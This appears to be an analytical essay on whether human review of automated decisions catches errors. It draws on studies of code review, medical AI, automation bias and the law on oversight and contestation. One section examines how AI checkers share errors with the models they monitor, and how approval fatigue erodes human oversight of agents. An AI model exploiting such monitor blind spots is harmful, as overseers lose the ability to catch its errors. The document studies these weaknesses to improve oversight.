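To check an output, someone has to know what a right answer would look like. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) sorts work by novelty and verifiability. Novelty is the share of a task's decisions for which the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. Verifiability is the degree to which a machine can check the result. The last column below applies Liang's illustrative formula to tasks that are 10 percent novel ("routine") and 80 percent novel ("new"), where one unit is the effort of telling the AI what to do in one decision.

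| Work | Example | What people still have to do | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, a machine can check it | Simple bug fixes | Very little | 0.04 |
| Routine, no machine check | Standard reports | Review the output | 0.17 |
| New, a machine can check it | A new algorithm with a set of tests | Say what they want | 0.18 |
| New, no machine check | Product strategy | Say what they want and review the output | 0.87 |

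These numbers are illustrations, not measurements, because they depend on values Liang chose, including an assumption that the AI corrects 80 percent of its own mistakes when a machine check is available. Liang also assumes in the formula that machine checks reduce the effort of saying what one wants, but is inconsistent about this in the text.

The distinction is still useful for automated decisions about people. Most benefit claims are routine but hard for a machine to verify fully, so a person's job is to check them. Occasionally, a claimant's situation is one the rules didn't anticipate, such as a new kind of gig work. The reviewer then has no right answer to compare the output with until someone with authority decides what the rule should mean. A law that only lets reviewers confirm or reject the output doesn't provide for such cases.

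Liang also explains why long tasks are hard to oversee. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it finishes 100 steps without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. To keep an 80 percent chance that each stretch between checks is free of errors, a person has to check the work every 22 steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, the interval grows to 223 steps, but if the agent's tasks also become ten times longer, the number of checks stays about the same.

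Liang concludes from such reasoning that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the agent is. That conclusion largely follows from the model's assumptions that every decision has a fixed chance of needing a person and takes a fixed amount of effort to inspect. Liang acknowledges that the simulations can't test these assumptions, because they draw random numbers under the same ones. Liang also acknowledges that automated tests or formal proofs could reduce the effort of inspection to almost nothing.

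### When output outgrows the reviewers

Software companies do have measurements, because their systems log every proposed code change and every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer proposed 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes.

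The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. As human review declined, automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of changes.

He and colleagues found no visible drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes. Perhaps the missing reviews had caught little, or the AI reviewers caught as much. Damage may also take longer to appear. These measures miss many defects and don't track whether the code has become harder to maintain, so He and colleagues can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company did not assign AI use at random, and it was unusually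 keen on AI, so other firms may see different results.

Code with tests is one of the easier outputs to check, and this company had its own reasons to want working software. Even so, when there were more changes to review, reviewers mostly approved the extra ones without comment. A legal duty to review every change would raise the share reviewed from 68 to 100 percent, but I see nothing in these records to suggest that reviewers would read more carefully.

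Public code repositories show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. But it was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between this group and other contributors.

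In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the burden of reviewing more code, perhaps partly because people then have to check the AI's comments, which 89 percent reported doing.

### AI checking AI

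A second AI model costs far less than a human reviewer, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. If one model checked another by answering the question itself and flagging any disagreement, it would miss the error on about 60 percent of the questions that both get wrong.

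More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Models that graded other models also overrated those weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. Kim and colleagues tested models that are now old, so the exact rates may have changed, but the problem has persisted. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI grader erred in the same places, so combining them helped little. Looking for contradictions between answers doesn't solve this either, because a shared error that is internally consistent doesn't produce any (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

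Catalini and colleagues' model includes a penalty for shared errors, which makes AI systems drift from human intentions much faster when AI does the checking. The measurements support the direction of this assumed effect but not its size. An AI checker still catches the errors it doesn't share, which may be enough for a check that uses few resources.

A good check must be independent of what it checks, and human review isn't always independent. In Michigan, staff could apply the same logic trees as the software. A reviewer who reads only an AI's summary of a file will miss whatever the summary left out. A database lookup involves no person, yet it can expose an invented citation that two AI models accepted. When human time is scarce, one good use of it is to investigate a random sample of the outputs that the AI checker passed, to find out how much the checker misses.

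### A law that asks whether the user can check

American law already uses ease of checking as a test for some medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it finalised in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

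To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that the developer state who the software is for and what information it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition however well the developer explains it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a single conference paper from 2004.

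Other conditions exclude software that analyses medical images or signals, and software that directs the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. A program that gives one specific answer normally counts as directing. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

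Software that fails any of the conditions can still reach the market. The law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA then regulates it as a device and must review many such products before sale. The law thus relies on clinicians to check the output when they can, and otherwise on the regulator. This is close to the rule the argument from difficulty supports.

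A weakness of the test is that a user can review the basis for a recommendation and still be unable to tell that the recommendation is wrong. A doctor who has read the clinical studies knows how often the software errs on average, but may have no idea whether it has erred for a particular patient. Conversely, a doctor can sometimes confirm a diagnosis with a simple medical test without knowing how the software reached it. The FDA says that developers may in some cases need to test whether users can review the basis in practice. A more direct test would give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each they changed.

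### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who can check an output today may lose the ability if software does most of the work. In the simplest version of Catalini and colleagues' model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising it in simulation, and lose a fixed share of that experience each year. Halving the practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of each check at a given wage. Catalini and colleagues expect junior staff to suffer first, because firms automate the entry-level tasks beginners learn from. Meanwhile, experts' corrections of the software's mistakes become training data for its next version.

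In this equation, people gain no experience from the time they spend checking. That seems too pessimistic for an investigator who works through twenty files a day, but about right for one who approves files without reading them.

Direct evidence on whether clinicians' unaided performance declines after they start using AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested for such a decline. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced the software,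 and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study had no randomised comparison, so a change in patient mix or season could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial that followed doctors over a longer period found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of procedures in the three phases. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their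 final rate was no better or worse than their starting rate.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range includes a modest loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The studies also counted different kinds of growth, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed fewer than 20 procedures in the final phase.

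Neither study followed people who had never learned to work without AI, the situation described in the model's warning about juniors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reported that trainees who had learned with the software did better in later colonoscopies, but it looked back at the records of only six doctors.

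Lawmakers have heard the warning anyway. At a July 2026 town hall on AI and work held by California State Senator Josh Becker's office, Wu cited a 16 percent relative fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI (*Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, 2026). Wu proposed apprenticeships in verification and practice in simulation. Either would aim to teach the skill directly, without requiring employers to keep every job in which people used to learn it. A regulator could also require reviewers to decide some cases before seeing the software's answer. That would give them practice and, if someone later established the right answers, show whether they could still find errors on their own.

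## Whether human reviewers catch errors: the evidence

An experiment on human review can measure the accuracy of people alone, software alone, and the two together. A hospital deciding whether to buy software for its doctors needs to know whether they are more accurate with it than without it. When a law adds a human reviewer to an automated decision, the relevant comparison is between the combination and the software alone. Many studies compare the combination only with people working alone, so they can't show whether the reviewer improved on the software's decisions.

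### Following the machine and overruling it

Much of the early research on automation bias took place in cockpits, where a fairly simple system either raised an alert or did not. Green (2022) reviews this work in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and finds that people failed to act because the system had raised no alert, or acted on a wrong alert despite contrary evidence. Both mistakes persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check.

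In London, police officers overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, according to a 2020 evaluation that Green cites.

American judges have tended to do the opposite. In many courts, a judge sees a statistical risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Studies from several jurisdictions found that judges often overrode recommendations to release and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. The racial gap is good evidence of a problem, but the overrides alone don't show how often the judges were wrong, because we can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

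The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, as they are expected to do under Article 14 of the AI Act. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had picked had done.

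One group decided without recommendations. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair model removed that preference but did not reduce bias based on nationality. The generic model turned the preference into discrimination against women.

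Yet participants often overrode the model. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful advice because it comes from a machine. Frequent overrides don't prove that review is working, since these reviewers disagreed with a biased model nearly half the time and it still biased their choices.

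Participants earned money for picking good performers but nothing for avoiding discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about firms that appoint reviewers without making fairness part of their job, but weaker evidence about firms that ask reviewers to look for bias. The centre's own summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that individual oversight isn't enough and that organisations should also monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions.

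### Why checking fails

Errors are usually rare, so reviewers learn from experience that approval is nearly always safe. They also seldom find out when they have missed an error. The professionals in the Commission's study complained that they never learned whether their own choices or the AI's had turned out well.

Time pressure makes it harder for reviewers to catch errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff check debt collectors' requests for default judgments, the rulings a creditor wins when the debtor never responds. The files average about 55 pages, and staff spend an average of four minutes on each case. In that time they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each.

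The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. The court's staff had no AI recommendations, so automation bias can't explain the errors they missed.

Reviewers who see the machine's answer tend to start from it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured this on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence, the kind that selective review would send to a person. People shown the model's suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Only 28.9 percent of those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer, so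 noticing an error often did not lead to correcting it.

People can also count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and a program read the same scan, and the doctor treats the program's opinion as independent confirmation, the doctor will become too confident. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models the consequences mathematically. In the model, a perfectly rational person never does worse with the AI's evidence than without it, and the pair beats both the person and the AI unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person knows. But when people combine evidence badly, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate.

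Fatigue matters most when an AI agent works for hours and repeatedly asks for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents erode the abilities people need to oversee them. While pursuing their own goal, users must also judge whether each step is safe, what it might lead to and how it fits the agent's plan. The agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, users suffer "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

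Users then take shortcuts. In one study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which careless approvals could reinforce bad work in the next model, because developers often train models on human feedback.

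This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence consists of users' accounts of their own boredom. Its claim that using AI erodes skill is also less settled than the paper suggests, since the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies disagree. Its argument about volume is stronger because it fits what happened at the software company, where reviewers faced twice as many code changes and approved most of the extra ones without comment. A rule that requires approval of every step of a long task may therefore lead reviewers to approve many steps with little checking.

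### Reviewers who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence of reviewers catching errors outside a laboratory comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A tool gives the hotline's screeners a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later enter care or be the subject of another call, and the screeners decide which calls to investigate. For some time after the tool's launch in August 2016, a technical fault fed it wrong data, so screeners saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 calls to see whether the screeners had followed the wrong ones.

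Screeners often did not follow scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

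Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. The county flagged the highest-risk calls for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag and close the call. Screeners overrode 43 percent of the flags caused only by the fault, compared with 34 percent of all flags. Not all of those overrides were mistakes, since the score was only one of several things screeners were supposed to consider.

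"Wrong" in this study means different from the recalculated score, often by only a point or two, and the recalculated score is itself a prediction. The study also couldn't isolate why the screeners succeeded. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had heard the call and could find the correct data in the county's records, even when the tool had used wrong data. They also think it helped that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners hired later, without that experience, might do worse.

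### How the Swedish trial divided the scans

The largest trial in this field tested breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard or screening with AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (1.55 per thousand, against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

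In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe using AI to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. The AI scored every scan from 1 to 10, on a scale its makers had calibrated so that about a tenth of scans fell at each level. One radiologist read each scan scoring 1 to 9, and two read each scan scoring 10. Earlier studies of the same software had found that the top tenth contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening detects.

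For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they first read each scan without the marks. For the riskiest 1 percent of scans, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, this arrangement required 46,345 readings in the AI group, compared with 83,231 in the standard group. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group. They called back 617 women in the AI group who turned out not to have cancer, compared with 614 in the standard group.

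This is strong evidence for selective review, but it doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI. No group of women was screened by AI alone, so the trial measured the effect of adding AI to radiologists' work. A British study of different software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, offers a partial comparison. On 115,973 past mammograms, Google's system alone found 54.1 percent of cancers, and the first human reader found 43.7 percent. These rates are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the British study also counted cancers that appeared later, during 39 months of follow-up.

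The software would also have raised more false alarms, about 57 per thousand healthy women instead of 48. When the researchers tried it at 12 working clinics, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset the threshold for raising an alarm. A problem like that shows up in results across many scans, and reviewing them one at a time might not reveal it.

### When the software is better than the reviewer

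*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

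The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most review laws require.

One experiment in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Participants made the AI's results less accurate on fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at spotting, but much more accurate on photographs of birds, which they were good at classifying. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The table lists these results with others that compare people and software.

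| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Judging statements true or false | 68.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Detecting lies | Poor in earlier studies | 90% | 76% | *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* |
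| Answering quiz questions | Just over a third | Just over half for an AI picked at random | 81.7% | *AI, Take the Wheel* |

The lie-detection result, from *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), is the clearest case of review making a strong model's output less accurate. In 1,000 statements, the model would make 100 mistakes, and people who saw its predictions would make 240. Even if they corrected none of the model's mistakes, they would have to change 140 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones. That is a wrongful override rate of at least 15.6 percent, far above the 1 percent that was enough to make review lose money in the benefits example. Giving people information about the model's accuracy and confidence didn't prevent these overrides. For the bird photographs, the same arithmetic gives a detection rate of at least 63 percent.

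Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did well, perhaps because choosing between two AIs' answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer is wrong. Only 7.7 percent of the teams' final answers differed from both AIs' answers. But the teams scored higher than the roughly 75 percent they would have got by always picking the better AI on each question, so they must sometimes have been right when both AIs were wrong.

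Newer studies have not overturned the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and pool experiments involving generative AI. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. That shortfall looks larger than the 0.23 found in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the average shortfall is growing.

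The 2026 estimate of the shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and since peer review takes time, few can have tested the strongest current models. Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons between studies don't establish causes.

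If the split found in 2024 persists, reviewers will lower accuracy on more tasks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues' forecast for their true-or-false task is consistent with this.

Whether reviewers improve on the AI can also depend on what is measured. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who used AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The experts were usually no better than the AI at identifying individual awakenings, but when they checked its work as a final quality control, they often beat it on the total counts that doctors use.

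### Green's critique

Green surveyed 41 laws, court rulings and official guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that they take three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful". His first objection is that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

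Organisations can easily evade a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token signature, and the ban doesn't cover the many public systems in which an official already makes the final decision. Officials with discretion can overrule the software, but studies mostly find that people do this badly. None of the documents defines "meaningful" involvement, but they suggest that reviewers should have authority to disagree with the software, should understand it and should weigh all the relevant information. Green answers that authority leads to bad overrides and that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. When people weigh information after seeing a risk score, they give more weight to risk, often without realising it.

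Green's second objection is that requiring oversight does harm even when nobody carries it out, because the requirement makes a faulty tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that can't change any sentence has no use, and if the court didn't trust the program to influence sentences, it should have kept it out of the courtroom.

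Oversight also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to the people who oversee it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. The investigators did work badly, but the chief and the vendors had chosen the system. Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show, before using a tool, that it is appropriate and that people can oversee it.

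Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take the second objection further in *Humanwashing*, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" with the environmental claims companies use to make products look green. They cite a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. This exclusion would have given companies a reason to say that a person was involved without explaining what the person did.

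The case against review as a safeguard is well supported for predictions about people, where Green draws much of his evidence, but weaker as a general claim. He mentions the Allegheny study only as an exception, and the meta-analysis published two years later found clear gains where people were better than the software. The claim about legitimacy rests on examples like *Loomis*, in which courts and officials used oversight to defend a tool, but nobody has measured how many tools would have been rejected without that defence.

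### Are bad conditions to blame?

Defenders of human review can attribute these failures to bad working conditions. Reviewers with enough time, their own information and a good interface might catch the errors that hurried reviewers miss. Green accepts that better design would help somewhat, citing experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion.

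Worledge and colleagues gave some of the 66 law students in their Los Angeles study an AI assistant that checked each legal requirement and quoted the passages in the file that supported its recommendation. For the average requirement, these students were 6 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those working without it. On requirements that took a lot of searching, they made up to 62 percent fewer errors. These results show that a good tool helps people check a file, but not that the students improved on the assistant's own answers. The students all had more time than court staff do, so the gains in a real court could differ.

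But the hotel and bird experiment counts against the reply as a general defence. Working conditions were the same for both tasks, yet review lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the hotel task and raised it by seventeen on the bird task. The tasks differed in how well people could do them. Green makes the related point that agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Giving reviewers more time won't help if they have no further information to consult.

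Poor review conditions therefore explain many failures where the answer is in a file, as in debt cases and benefit claims. They explain much less where the software is better at the judgement and the reviewer sees the same information. Good conditions also cost money. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases took about 14 minutes per case, and three of them reviewed each one. With just one 14-minute review per case, the court's 30,000 requests a year would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

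Improving conditions doesn't answer the second objection either. If a tool is unjust however accurate it is, as critics say of police facial recognition, good reviewers make the tool harder to oppose. Measuring reviewers' accuracy can't settle whether to use the tool at all.

### Conditions under which reviewers added accuracy

Few of these studies varied one condition at a time, so most of the list rests on what successful cases had in common.

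- **The reviewers were better at the task than the software.** This has the strongest support, from the 2024 meta-analysis and the bird photographs.
- **They had information that the software lacked or had got wrong.** The Allegheny screeners had heard the call and could open the original records.
- **They could do the work without the software.** The Allegheny screeners had done so before the tool arrived, and most of the Swedish radiologists had more than five years' experience.
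- **They could check the output against evidence quickly.** The Los Angeles assistant quoted the file, so a student could confirm or reject a recommendation by reading a few lines. The measured gain there was over students without the assistant, not over the assistant alone.
- **They formed a view before seeing the software's answer.** Experiments that Green cites support this directly. The Swedish radiologists also read each scan before seeing the marks, but the trial didn't test that step separately.
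- **They spent their effort where it was most likely to matter.** The Swedish trial saved a second reading on about nine scans in ten. In the true-or-false experiment, accuracy rose when people decided only the cases about which the software was unsure.
- **They had more than one answer to choose from.** Only the quiz study supports this, and its participants were answering trivia.

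## Reasons for human review that do not depend on accuracy

If an agency's software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a reviewer, accuracy alone would favor dropping the reviewer. Defenders of human review give other reasons to keep one. They argue that people should be able to contest decisions about them, that a grave decision by a machine offends human dignity, that somebody has to answer for the result, and that the public won't accept machine decisions as fair. These reasons call for different kinds of human involvement, and having an official silently check every file satisfies almost none of them.

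### Contesting a decision

Nobody should lose a benefit, a job or their liberty through a decision they can't challenge. To challenge it, they must know the reasons for it and be able to put their case to someone who can change the decision. Some therefore argue that if software makes the decision, a person must be available to hear the challenge.

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how automation weakened this protection in American public administration. Programmers changed more than 900 of Colorado's benefit rules when they turned them into code. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its health coverage in six months. The software kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so even caseworkers could not trace a mistake.

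Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or the programmers may have got the rule wrong. The software also included a question about whether the applicant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required, and the answer may have affected the result. Nobody can tell the woman which of these happened, so she doesn't know what to dispute.

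A hearing in front of a person doesn't solve this if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. Citron therefore wants software to keep an audit trail, a record of every fact and rule it applied. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias and would have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Citron also wants courts to change how they apply the *Mathews* test. An expert who charges $50,000 to examine the code is too expensive if the court counts only one claimant's $5,000. If the same flaw affects a thousand claimants, the expert could prevent $5 million in losses. (These figures are invented.)

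European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

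The ruling helps people contest decisions, but it doesn't require a human reviewer. Software can calculate what would have changed a credit score, probably better than a loan officer could. It can also handle more of an appeal than it could when Citron wrote, because a language model can read the letter, consider a fact that the original form didn't cover, and reply in plain language. The remaining reasons to use a human reviewer are that a second AI model may make the same errors as the first, and that an official can have authority to set aside a rule that the programmers got wrong. Citron adds that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as those in which people can plead extenuating circumstances.

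### Whether an appeal is enough

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies rights to contest by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it concentrates on procedure or also gives people substantive rights. Article 22 of the GDPR sets a general standard. It lets people contest certain decisions but doesn't specify what evidence the organisation must consider or whether a decision takes effect while it is being contested.

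The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, is much more precise. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within 90 days. Nobody reviews the charge beforehand, but the customer loses little by waiting. Michigan, by contrast, collected the money first and left people to appeal afterwards.

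An appeal can let a person contest a decision as well as prior review can if the notice reaches them and gives the grounds, and if the loss is either postponed until the appeal is decided or easy to reverse. An appeal can even be better, because an official who reviews a file in advance may never speak to the person it concerns. If the person can't wait for an appeal, for example because they would have no money for food, the argument supports a hearing before the decision takes effect, rather than just another official's approval, which would not give them a chance to speak.

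The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that appeals are fair even when they work. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq argues that the people who appeal will not all be like Taylor, even though her case seems to show why everyone should be able to reach a person. Some will have been correctly refused and will give false information, which the official won't always detect. People with more money and education will probably appeal more often. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, published by Psyche, Huq gives the example of wealthy parents who win higher grades for children who deserved the low ones.

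This objection is strong where an appeal depends on persuasion, but much weaker where the appellant can point to a record, as Taylor could. An agency can also reduce the advantage of better-off people by making appeals free and simple, or by contacting people itself before they suffer a serious loss. Huq's prediction about who appeals is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than measurement.

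### The dignity argument

The strong form of the dignity argument is that it is wrong for a machine to make a grave decision about a person, however accurate the decision is. It starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. People can give reasons and respond to them. On this view, a machine that sorts people by their data doesn't recognise this capacity, and so treats them as objects.

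Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar principle in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Court held that shooting it down would treat the passengers as objects and deprive them of their rights. The ruling supports the principle that the state must not treat people this way, but a minister would have given the order under that law, so having a human decide does not prevent such treatment.

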